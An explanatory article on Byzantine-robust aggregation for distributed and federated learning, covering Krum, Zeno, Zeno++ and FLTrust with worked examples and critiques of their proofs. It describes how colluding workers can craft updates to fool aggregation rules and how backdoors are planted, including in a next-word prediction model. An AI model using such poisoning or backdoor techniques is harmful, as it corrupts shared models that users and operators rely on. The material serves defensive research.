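# Byzantine-robust aggregation with server-side data, and whether it carries over to federated learning

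## What is a false gradient, and why is it hard to recognise?

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a set of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers at once when some of them may return wrong results. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport and two co-authors published in 1982. In this problem, generals must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Computer scientists have since used "Byzantine" for any part of a system that may do anything, whether because it is malicious or broken.

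In machine learning, the problem arises wherever a central computer has to combine numbers that it did not compute itself. Some defences only compare those numbers with each other. Others compare them with a trusted dataset that the central computer holds, or with the results of giving the same computation to several machines. This second kind of defence suits a data centre well, but it is much less clear whether it carries over to federated learning, where the training data stays on people's phones or inside separate organisations.

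### How distributed training works

A model is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data with its current parameters. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples.

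Even then one machine is often too slow. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, mention that Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier in 2012. They describe the usual arrangement, in which one server holds the model and n workers do the heavy computation. A round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters x to every worker.
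2. Each worker draws a batch of data and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch.
3. Each worker sends its gradient back. Worker i's vector is gᵢ.
4. The server combines the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule F, normally the average, and replaces x with x − γ·F(g₁, …, gₙ), where γ is the step size.

The server averages the workers' vectors to cancel noise. Each worker uses a different batch, so honest workers return slightly different vectors, scattered around the true gradient. *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023), a tutorial from the Swiss university EPFL, attributes much of the difficulty to this scatter. If all honest workers returned the same vector, the server could simply take a majority vote.

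Averaging also gives every worker unlimited influence. Suppose a model has a single parameter and five workers, and the four honest workers return 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3. An attacker who controls the fifth worker and wants the server to use −10 can send −62, which makes the five numbers sum to −50 and average −10. In general, one of n workers can force the average to any target U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other workers' vectors. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a weighted average with fixed weights does not help either, as long as none of the weights is zero. The server could give the bad worker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which worker that is.

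A crude limit on size would catch −62 but miss less extreme false values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warn that even a few Byzantine machines can do significant damage with moderate values that are hard to detect. Suppose the fifth worker sends 2. The average drops only from 3 to 2.8, but the attacker can repeat this every round and in every coordinate of a model with millions of parameters. An honest worker has also sent 2, so the server cannot identify the false gradient from its value alone.

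### What the attacker can do

The standard threat model is deliberately pessimistic. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) assumes that up to f of the n participants are Byzantine, with f below n/2, and that the server does not know which. Byzantine participants can send any vector, coordinate with each other, and see everything that passes between the honest participants and the server. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that they know the aggregation rule, so a defence cannot rely on keeping its method secret. The server is assumed to be reliable, but because some participants may be Byzantine, it aims to minimise the loss over the honest participants' data rather than over everyone's.

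A false gradient can arise without malice. Pinot and Gupta list software bugs, hardware crashes and irrelevant data alongside hacked machines, and a memory fault that flips the sign bit of a number turns a good gradient into one that points exactly the wrong way. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) also allows for the set of faulty workers to change from round to round, in which case banning a worker found faulty in one round does not prevent faults from other workers later.

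A rule that withstands so strong an attacker will also withstand any weaker one, but its designers may give something up for protection they don't need. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by researchers from Google and some two dozen other institutions, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019) suggest that the Byzantine model may be too strong for attackers who can only tamper with training data, and that a rule built for that narrower threat might perform better.

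Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse overall or to stop training from converging. A backdoor attack leaves average accuracy intact and changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses. Kairouz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds, either whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture or whenever the car is green. Most theorems about Byzantine robustness concern untargeted attacks and offer little assurance against backdoors, since a model can be close to optimal on average and still get every green car wrong. Their survey cites one experiment in which controlling 10% of the devices was enough to plant a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server.

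### Rules that compare updates with each other

The obvious fix is to replace the average with a rule whose result a few extreme values cannot shift far. Three such rules appear in nearly every paper on the subject.

- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the middle one of the n values.
- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter (f of each, in the usual setting) and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues analysed both this rule and the median.
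- Krum gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the update with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.

Here is what the four rules make of the five-worker example, with f = 1:

| Rule | Fifth worker sends −62 | Fifth worker sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −10 | 2.8 |
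| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Krum | 3 | 2, after a tie |

All three robust rules withstand the −62. Under the quiet attack, however, Krum gives four of the five updates the same score, and the tie-break (lowest worker number wins) selects a 2, in this case the honest one.

Krum compares each update only with its near neighbours to prevent a specific attack. Two colluding workers can fool a server that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If the honest workers send 2, 3, 3 and 4, one colluder can send 600 and the other 122.4, which is the mean of the other five values. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 122.4. Krum leaves the farthest vectors out of each score, so the 600 no longer makes 122.4 the best choice.

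In practice people often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. To measure a rule's robustness, the paper divides the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest updates by the spread of the honest updates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The worst value this ratio can reach, over all possible inputs, is the rule's robustness coefficient. For every rule that works only from the updates, the coefficient is at least f/(n − 2f), and no such rule is robust unless n − 2f is positive.

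Honest workers must be a majority. If half the workers were Byzantine, they could all compute ordinary gradients on another dataset, and the server would have no grounds for choosing between the two equal groups. The bound also worsens well before that point. With ten workers, it is 1/8 for one Byzantine worker and 2 for four. Krum's original guarantee has a stricter requirement, 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most three Byzantine workers out of ten.

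Honest updates must also resemble one another. The bound limits the error only to a multiple of the honest spread, so when honest gradients differ widely, an attacker can cause a large error even under the best rule. Yin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for workers that each hold m examples from a common distribution. They show that for a strongly convex loss, and up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm). Adding workers while the Byzantine share stays the same shrinks 1/√(nm) but not (f/n)/√m. More data per worker shrinks (f/n)/√m because it brings the honest gradients closer together.

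Attackers have learned to keep false gradients within the spread of honest ones. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, observe that robust rules often assume that honest updates are similar and malicious ones are outliers. Colluders can exploit this by sending updates that are suspiciously alike, so that a rule that rewards closeness treats them as the most trustworthy group. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points to attacks from 2019 and 2020 that get past the standard defences, and concludes that replacing the average with a robust rule is not enough for a provable guarantee.

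### Federated learning

Everything so far works the same way whether the workers are machines in one building or strangers' phones, but the two settings differ in who has the data. In federated learning, a term McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016, many clients train a model together, coordinated by a server. Each client keeps its raw data and sends only updates. An update is often the total change in the client's copy of the model after several local steps of SGD, rather than a single gradient. Google uses federated learning for its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple has used it to recognise "Hey Siri".

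Kairouz and colleagues contrast federated learning with training in a data centre, where between one and a thousand machines share a central dataset, any machine can read any part of it, and the operator can shuffle and redistribute the data freely. In federated learning, the operator cannot change how the data is divided. "Cross-silo" projects connect perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, most of which take part in every round. "Cross-device" projects draw on a population of up to ten billion phones and other devices. A typical device takes part at most once, and 5% or more of the devices in a round may drop out before it ends.

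The server can therefore neither access nor control the clients' data, as *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the cross-device case, it also has little chance to build up a track record for any client. Clients' data also differs for innocent reasons, since people type different things, and this widens the spread of gradients in which an attacker can hide.

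Even the majority condition is harder to guarantee when only some clients take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the condition depends on the share of Byzantine clients among those taking part in a given round, not their share of the population. If a tenth of a very large population is Byzantine and each round draws ten clients at random, about one round in 600 will contain five or more Byzantine clients, and training runs for many rounds. Drawing thousands of clients per round, as large deployments do, makes it extremely rare for Byzantine clients to make up half or more of a round.

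### Right or wrong relative to some data

In the earlier example, two workers both sent 2. One computed it from a batch of examples and the other made it up. If the server had the second worker's batch, it could redo the calculation, get 4, say, and know that the 2 was false. Without the batch, the server can't check, because the 2 is a correct gradient for some data, just not for the data the worker was supposed to use.

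A client that invents its data could still hand over the whole dataset and prove that it did every computation correctly, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) note in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They also show that in personalised federated learning, where each user gets their own model alongside the shared one, any gradient attack that converges can be matched by poisoned data that does equal harm. The proof requires a convex loss and a learnability condition, which linear and logistic regression meet, but it does not cover deep networks. Still, the result shows that a correctly computed gradient can be unsafe to use, and that a server which verifies only the computation can end up with the attacker's model.

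The data the server holds therefore determines what it can check. It may hold the worker's own data, as in the volunteer computing that Xie and colleagues describe, where a coordinator keeps the full dataset and assigns pieces of it to volunteers. It can then have the same piece computed twice and compare the answers. If it holds only a sample from the same distribution, it can't determine the exact vector a worker should have sent, but it can test whether an update lowers the loss on examples like the worker's. If it holds neither, as in the setting Ergisi and colleagues choose for their defence, it has only n, f and the updates, so it can only compare the updates with each other.

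## How can a server test each update on its own data?

Before using an update, a server that holds a few examples of its own can apply the update to a copy of the model and check whether the loss on those examples goes down. An honest gradient usually lowers the loss and a harmful one usually raises it. The server doesn't compare the workers with each other, so the test can work even when most of them are Byzantine.

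### Zeno's score

Xie and colleagues built their 2019 aggregation rule, Zeno, around this test. Every update u gets a score:

Score(u) = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the current model, γ is the step size, and f_r is the average loss on a few examples that the server has just drawn. (f without a subscript is still the number of Byzantine workers.) The first two terms measure how much the loss falls if the server applies only the update u. The last term subtracts a small constant ρ times the update's squared length, because a short false update does less damage than a long one.

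A round of training then has four steps:

1. The server sends x to all n workers and waits for every update to arrive.
2. It draws fresh examples and computes each update's score on them.
3. It drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the other n − b.
4. It takes a step along that average.

The server draws its examples only after the updates have arrived, because an attacker who knew the examples in advance could compute an update that lowers the loss on those examples and raises it on everything else. The attacker can still know what kind of data the server has, but not which examples it will use this time.

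The operator has to choose b in advance, and b must be at least f. Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss is x²/2, so the true gradient at x = 1 is 1 and the current loss is 0.5. Three honest workers send 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and four Byzantine workers each send −1. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the scores are as follows.

| Update | x after the step | Loss after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
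| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.151 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.387 |
| −1 (four workers) | 1.50 | 1.125 | −0.635 |

The median of the seven updates is −1, and applying it would more than double the loss. Zeno with b = 4 drops the four false updates and returns 1, the true gradient.

The choice of b matters. With b = 3, one false update gets through and Zeno returns 0.5, so training moves at half speed. With b = 5, it returns 1.05 but discards one honest worker's update. Xie and colleagues say Zeno needs only one honest worker, and it does accept b = n − 1. But at that setting the server keeps only one update per round and discards the rest, however many are honest.

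### The convergence theorem

The theorem has three main assumptions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Honest gradients must have a variance of at most V and a mean squared length of at most G. The server's examples must give an unbiased estimate of the global loss F, so that f_r(x), averaged over all the draws the server might make, equals F(x).

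For a step size of at most 1/L and a suitable ρ, Xie and colleagues then bound the expected change in the loss over one round:

E[F(new x)] − F(x) ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + γ(b − f + 1)(n − f)V/(n − b)² + (L + β)γ²G/2

where β is 2ρ/γ². The first term is the progress that training makes. The other two are the most that noise and attackers together can take away from it. Over T rounds with γ = 1/(L√T), the average squared length of the gradient is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T, plus 2(b − f + 1)(n − f)V/(n − b)².

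The proof starts by ranking all n updates by score and ranking the honest ones separately. The third-best update overall must score at least as well as the third-best honest one, since otherwise three honest updates would outrank it and it would be fourth at best. The same holds at every rank. Because b is at least f, the server keeps no more updates than there are honest workers, so each kept update scores at least as well as the honest update of the same rank. Some kept updates may well be Byzantine, but the same guarantee applies to them.

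However, the server tests each update separately but applies the average of those it keeps. If the loss is convex, the average of several steps that lower the loss also lowers it, but otherwise two steps that each lower the loss in different directions can average to one that doesn't. The length penalty covers this case, which is why the theorem requires a larger ρ when the loss curves downwards more sharply.

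The part of the bound that contains V does not shrink with more rounds, so the claim that Zeno converges as fast as training without faults is true only of the 1/√T term. In ordinary SGD, each gradient is correct on average, so errors cancel over many small steps. When the server selects updates by score, the selected updates may no longer be correct on average, and the bound must cover the worst possible selection. With 20 workers of whom 12 are Byzantine, the V term is V/4 if b is exactly 12, but 5V if the operator sets b = 16 as a safety margin. Larger batches on the workers reduce V.

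### A mistake in the proof

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in this proof. The proof treats the server's loss f_r as an unbiased estimate of F at the next model. The estimate is unbiased at any point chosen independently of the server's examples, but Zeno uses those examples to choose the next model, so that model will tend to look better on them than it is.

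Xie and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a single server example is enough in principle, because the variance of f_r doesn't appear in the bound. A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose half of all examples have the loss (x − 1)²/2 and the other half (x + 1)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 0, where the model already is. One honest worker with a very large batch sends 0, while two colluders send 2 and −2. The server draws one example and, with b = 2, keeps only the best update. If the example is of the first kind, −2 wins with a score of 0.46 against 0 for the honest update. If it is of the second kind, 2 wins by the same margin. Either way, the model leaves the optimum and the true loss doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the theorem would allow no increase. Drawing the example late doesn't help, because the colluders have covered both cases.

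With a hundred examples instead of one, the two kinds would nearly balance and the colluders would gain very little from the trick, so the size of the server's sample matters. Molodtsov and colleagues prove a bound for their own method that includes a term for the gap between the server's loss and the true loss. This term is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples the server holds.

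### The unbiased-sample premise

A very large sample is no use if it comes from the wrong data. For instance, the server might hold only the first of the same two kinds of example. At x = 0.5 the true gradient is 0.5, so following it would move the model towards 0. On the server's examples that step raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.281, so the honest update gets a negative score, while an update that moves the model towards 1 gets a positive one.

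A server that owns the whole training set satisfies the premise by drawing from that set at random, even if it gives every worker a different part of the data, as a coordinator of volunteer computing might. Xie and colleagues prove a separate, much weaker result for divided data. Its leftover error includes 4bG/n, and the squared length of the true gradient can never exceed G, so the bound rules nothing out once the server drops a quarter or more of the updates. The evidence that Zeno works on divided data therefore has to come from experiments.

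A server that doesn't own the data must get a representative sample of it. Molodtsov and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect a sample of every device's data, and that collecting one would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

### Zeno on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Twenty workers trained a small convolutional network with batches of 100 images. The server drew four images per round to test the updates. Either 8 workers were faulty, with b set to 9, or 12 were faulty, with b set to 16. Each result is an average over ten runs.

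There were two kinds of fault. In label flipping, a faulty worker computes its gradient on wrong labels, with class 0 changed to 9, class 1 to 8 and so on. In sign flipping, it sends the negative of its gradient. To make sign flipping more harmful, all the faulty workers sent the same reversed gradient.

Without faults, Zeno learned as fast as plain averaging. With 8 label-flipping workers, it did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than Krum, the median or the average. With 12 sign-flipping workers, it was the only rule that avoided catastrophic failure.

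Plain averaging did surprisingly well against 8 sign-flippers. The 8 reversed gradients were no larger than the 12 honest ones and cancelled only part of them, so the average was still about a fifth of the true gradient and pointed in the right direction. If 12 of the 20 gradients are reversed, the average points in the opposite direction.

False gradients were harder to tell from honest ones when each worker had its own separate part of the data. Zeno still made reasonable progress under label flipping, while the other rules, especially Krum, did much worse. The server could still draw its four images from the entire dataset, so this experiment does not test the case where workers keep their data private.

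Zeno also worked with a single server image per round, and using 16 improved it only slightly. This agrees with the optimistic reading of the theorem, but none of the faulty workers tried to exploit the server's test as the two colluders did above. The comparison at 12 faulty workers is also weak evidence against Krum and the median, which were not designed to handle a Byzantine majority.

The server's extra work is modest. It evaluates the loss of 21 models (the current one and one for each update) on four images, for a total of 84 evaluations, while Krum computes 190 distances between pairs of updates. Xie and colleagues treat an evaluation and a distance as the same amount of computation, which somewhat understates Zeno's relative workload, because a convolutional network uses each parameter many times per image. Still, 84 evaluations are less work than one worker does on its batch of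 100, and the number of evaluations grows in proportion to n, while Krum's number of distances grows with n².

### Doing without b

Later loss tests don't require guessing the number of attackers. Molodtsov and colleagues weight each update in proportion to how much it lowers the loss on the server's data, and ignore any update that raises it. They also carry over part of each worker's weight from earlier rounds, because an honest gradient can occasionally raise the loss by chance. In the seven-worker example, their rule without the carry-over returns about 1.004 and needs no b. Gauntlet, a system that lets anyone on the internet help train language models, also scores contributions by their effect on the loss.

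*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the clients into two groups. The server uses its trusted data to compute the loss of each client's model, splits the losses into a low and a high cluster, and averages the models in the low one. The experiments used ten clients, five of which turned malicious in round 15 of 50. Under label flipping, the average accuracy after the attack began was as follows (MNIST is a set of handwritten digits).

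| Rule | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| Median | 33.2% | 41.3% |
| MultiKrum | 65.1% | 49.8% |
| Loss clustering | 64.9% | 98.4% |

Without an attack, loss clustering reached 67.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on MNIST, and it came close to both figures under attack. MultiKrum did just as well on CIFAR-10, but only because the experimenters set its number of attackers to five, the correct value. On MNIST it failed because the label-flippers' models were more similar to each other than the honest models were.

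The loss test was tried under favorable conditions, though. The clients' and server's data all came from the same distribution, and for CIFAR-10 the server had about 5,000 trusted images, as many as each client. Because the test splits the losses into two groups, the server discards at least one client in practically every round, even when all of them are honest. This did almost no harm here, because the remaining clients had the same kind of data. If clients' data differed, the server would tend to discard the honest clients whose data was least like its own. Kritharakis and colleagues leave that case to future work.

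### Zeno++: testing updates one at a time

Zeno has to wait for every worker, so one slow machine holds up all the others. Asynchronous training removes this wait because the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives, and the worker then fetches the latest model and continues. But the server then has only one gradient at a time and nothing to rank it against. It could save the last twenty gradients and rank those, but one fast Byzantine worker might have sent them all, and if workers are anonymous, the server can't tell.

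In Zeno++, published in 2020, Xie and colleagues replaced the ranking with a pass mark. They also made the test cheaper, since a server that receives a constant stream of gradients can't run the model on every one. For a small step, the fall in the loss is roughly the slope multiplied by the step:

f_s(x) − f_s(x − γg) ≈ γ⟨v, g⟩

Here f_s is the loss on examples from the server's validation set, v is the gradient of that loss, and g is the worker's gradient. The inner product ⟨v, g⟩ is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The server computes v once and uses it for up to k updates, refreshing it in the background. Before the test, it rescales g to the same length as v, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long vector. It then accepts g if

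γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where ε sets how lenient the test is. In the earlier example v is 1, and the server rescales all three honest updates to 1. With ε = 0.1 the pass mark is −0.05. The honest updates score 0.49 and pass, while the false ones score −0.51 and fail.

Because g and v have the same length, the test depends only on the angle between them. With the settings used for CIFAR-10, g passes if the cosine of that angle is at least 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². While v is long, g has to point at least roughly the same way. As training settles and v gets shorter, the test becomes more lenient. Once ‖v‖² drops below about 0.1, every vector passes, even one pointing in exactly the opposite direction. The rescaling limits the damage, because by then all steps are short.

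In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Xie and colleagues set aside 2,500 training images for the server and divided the rest among ten workers. Byzantine workers sent their gradient multiplied by −10. With four Byzantine workers, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than asynchronous training without an attack. With eight, it learned more slowly still but made reasonable progress, while undefended training failed. Kardam, an earlier asynchronous defence that rejected nearly all the honest gradients as well as the false ones, also failed.

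Zeno++ also rejected between 47% and 61% of honest gradients on CIFAR-10, even with no attackers present. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, it rejected only about 10%. Discarding half the honest work is a serious drawback for a project that uses many machines to save time. The accepted gradients still helped, since a model trained only on the server's 2,500 validation images did badly. The server did little computation because it computed a 128-image gradient only once every ten updates, an average of 12.8 image gradients per update.

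Zeno++ no longer requires the server's validation set to be an unbiased sample, as long as its gradient stays close to the true one, with a mean squared difference of at most V₃. The convergence bound contains an error term proportional to (√γ/α)(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε), where V₁ bounds the squared length of the gradients and α is a constant that relates ρ to γ. Xie and colleagues make this term vanish by choosing a smaller γ for longer training.

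Their conditions don't really permit this. The theorem requires ρ to be at least α√γ·V₁/V₂, where V₂ is the smallest squared length that v can have. But if ρ is larger than γ(1 + ε/V₂), even a perfect gradient fails the test. As γ gets smaller, both conditions can hold only if α shrinks along with √γ. The error term then stays the same, so a mismatch between the server's data and everyone else's leaves a permanent error in the bound.

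Later analyses include this error explicitly in their bounds. *ZenoPS* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2022) moves the test from the server to separate validator machines and extends it to updates made of several local steps. Its error bound has a term that grows with the distance between the validation gradient and the true one, and running more rounds does not remove it. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) applies a score much like that of Zeno++ to gradients compressed by random projections, which greatly reduce the dimension of vectors while roughly preserving the inner products that the test needs. Its bound also has a fixed term for the mismatch between the validation and true gradients.

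Zeno++ used a first-order approximation to turn a test of the loss into a comparison of directions. FLTrust, a defence from later in 2020, uses that comparison to weight clients.

### Backdoors

All these rules score an update by its effect on the server's own examples. If none of those examples contains a backdoor's trigger, an update with the backdoor can lower the loss as much as one without it. The two updates then get the same score, apart from any penalty for length.

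*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) shows that a backdoor can have little effect on a model's ordinary performance. In one experiment, the attacker planted ten backdoors at once in a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. Each was meant to make the model complete a certain sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The model gave the attacker's word at least 90% of the time for each backdoor, while its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1%. The paper notes that the usual measures of quality show how well a model has learned its main task, "but not what else it has learned".

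More test data makes the server's estimate of the average loss more precise, but it helps against a backdoor only if some of the data contains the trigger, which the attacker chooses. Limiting the length of updates hinders the attacker somewhat, since planting more backdoors took a larger update, but it doesn't distinguish a backdoor from an unusual, honest contribution.

A stricter test can easily reject honest updates instead of malicious ones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* also considers a server that rejects any update with unusually low accuracy on the main task, and finds that attackers who control a few participants can keep their accuracy normal. Honest participants often failed to do so. In 100 rounds of image training with unevenly divided data, 28 of 100 participants submitted at least one model that was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing among ten classes, although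 the shared model had already reached 91%.

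## How can a small trusted dataset supply a reference direction?

A server with its own examples can also compute an update, g₀, from them, as an honest worker would, and compare every update it receives with g₀. The server's update is noisy because it comes from few examples, but no attacker has altered it. Zeno++ used such a comparison to accept or reject updates. Other methods vary in whether they compare distance or direction, and in how they handle an update that differs too much from g₀.

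Suppose a model has two parameters, g₀ is (1, 0), and three workers send (3, 4), (2, 0) and (−5, 0). Their plain average is (0, 1.33), which has no component in the direction of g₀.

### Distance and reputation

*Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Cao and Lai, 2019) filters updates by their distance from g₀. The server accepts an update g only if ‖g − g₀‖ ≤ ξ‖g₀‖, where ξ is a constant. It then averages the accepted updates and g₀, weighting each by the number of examples behind it. With ξ at about 0.27, as in one experiment, the server would reject all three updates above and use g₀ alone. This includes (2, 0), which points in exactly the right direction but is too long.

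In that experiment, 100 workers fitted a linear regression and the server held 1,000 examples. When 90 workers sent reversed gradients, training still converged and reached a lower loss than the server did using only its own examples. With 60 such workers, training took 140 rounds to reach a given loss, while the server alone took 300.

Cao and Lai prove that the model ends up near the best one however many workers are Byzantine, but they acknowledge that the bound is no tighter than for training on the server's examples alone, because in the worst case every worker is Byzantine and sends vectors that just pass the test. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which has curvature of at least some fixed μ > 0 everywhere. The bound shrinks from round to round only if ξ is below μ/(2L), where L is the largest curvature. That limit was 0.005 in the regression experiment, so the theorem does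 not cover the value of 0.27 that worked.

*ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) instead keeps a reputation score for each worker. In the faster of its two versions, the score is a running average of the inner products between the worker's gradients and the server's. The server multiplies each gradient by its sender's score and adds up the results. A worker that always reverses its gradient gets a negative score, so the multiplication restores the gradient's original direction. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with eight workers and 250 server images, training went about as well when all eight workers reversed their gradients as when none did.

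This works only while attackers behave consistently. If a worker with a negative score starts sending correct gradients, the server applies them backwards until the score recovers. The convergence proof rules this out by assuming a much weaker attacker than a Byzantine worker, one that multiplies its true gradient by random noise whose distribution never changes. In the experiments, the faster version failed once half the workers joined an attack that hides small, coordinated errors within the spread of honest gradients.

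### FLTrust

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to federated learning. (Its first author, Xiaoyu Cao, is not the Xinyang Cao of Cao and Lai.) The server collects a small, clean root dataset, typically of 100 examples. The operator can ask its own employees to type data for a keyboard model, as Google did for Gboard, or pay people to label digits for a digit-recognition model.

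Each round of FLTrust has five steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data for one or more steps and returns the change, gᵢ. The server does the same on the root dataset, with the same settings, and obtains g₀.
3. The server computes cᵢ, the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. The client's trust score is cᵢ if that is positive and 0 otherwise.
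4. The server rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the model by α times the result, where α is the step size.

As a formula, the aggregate is

g = Σ max(cᵢ, 0) · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

In the example, the three updates fare as follows.

| Update | Cosine with g₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
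| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (−5, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The weighted sum is 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (1, 0) = (1.36, 0.48). Dividing by the total weight of 1.6 gives (0.85, 0.3).

The client that sent (3, 4) still pulls the model somewhat to one side, as it should if it is honest and has unusual data. The clients' updates therefore give FLTrust information beyond the server's own direction. FLTrust also needs no estimate of f and adds no work for the clients. The server does about as much training as one client and computes one cosine per update, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates.

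### What each step prevents

Clients can falsify the direction or length of an update. Weighting by cosine similarity to g₀ addresses direction, and it reduces the weight of an update that is only partly aligned with g₀ instead of excluding it.

FLTrust sets negative cosines to zero because it divides by the sum of the scores. ByGARS does not, so it can make good use of negative scores. If the third client kept its score of −1 in FLTrust, the total weight in the example would fall from 1.6 to 0.6 and the result would be (3.93, 0.8), more than four times as long as before. If another client also sent (−5, 0), the total would be −0.4 and the result would be (−8.4, −1.2), almost directly opposite to g₀.

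Rescaling keeps a client from gaining influence by sending a longer update, as it did in Zeno++. If the first client sent (300, 400) instead of (3, 4), FLTrust would still return (0.85, 0.3). Without rescaling, that client would move the result to about (114, 150). The length of g₀ is a sensible standard for how long an update should be at each stage of training. Rescaling also lengthens short updates, on the theory that these more often come from honest clients.

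Finally, the server leaves g₀ out of the average. Its cosine with itself is 1, so it would get at least as much weight as any client's update, even though it comes from only 100 examples.

Cao and colleagues tested variants of the rule on MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious and each client's data weighted towards one digit. The middle column below gives the worst result among four attacks meant to make the model fail generally. The last column gives the error when the attackers try to insert a backdoor. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

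| Variant | Error, no attack | Worst untargeted attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Negative cosines kept | 28% | 90% | 94% |
| No rescaling | 5% | 8% | 94% |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| g₀ included in the average | 7% | 94% | 8% |
| Root dataset alone, no clients | 21% | – | – |

Clipping the cosines and shortening long updates are both essential. Lengthening short updates made a difference of at most one percentage point. The collapse when g₀ is included in the average is odd, because adding one trustworthy vector to a hundred others should not help an attacker much. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the small root dataset, but that would more easily explain a slightly worse model than one that is wrong 94% of the time.

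The last row matters because earlier theory could not show that the clients contribute anything. Here they cut the error from 21% to 5%.

### The theorem and its premises

Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem for an arbitrary number of malicious clients. It has four main premises:

- The expected loss is strongly convex with curvature at least μ, and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
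- The root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from one distribution.
- Gradients of individual examples rarely take extreme values.
- Clients take a single local step per round.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model xₜ after t rounds satisfies

‖xₜ − x*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ‖x₀ − x*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

where x* is the best possible model and ρ determines how fast the starting error fades. The second term is the error that remains. It is proportional to Δ₁, which measures the noise in g₀:

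Δ₁ = σ₁ · √(2/|D₀|) · √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

Here |D₀| is the number of root examples, d is the number of parameters, and σ₁ is roughly how much a single example's gradient varies along any one direction. The noise grows with √(d/|D₀|) because each parameter adds its own sampling error. With 100 root examples and 100,000 parameters, the first square root is 0.14 and the second is 423, so Δ₁ is about 60σ₁. Reducing it to σ₁ would take about 360,000 root examples, six times the size of the MNIST training set.

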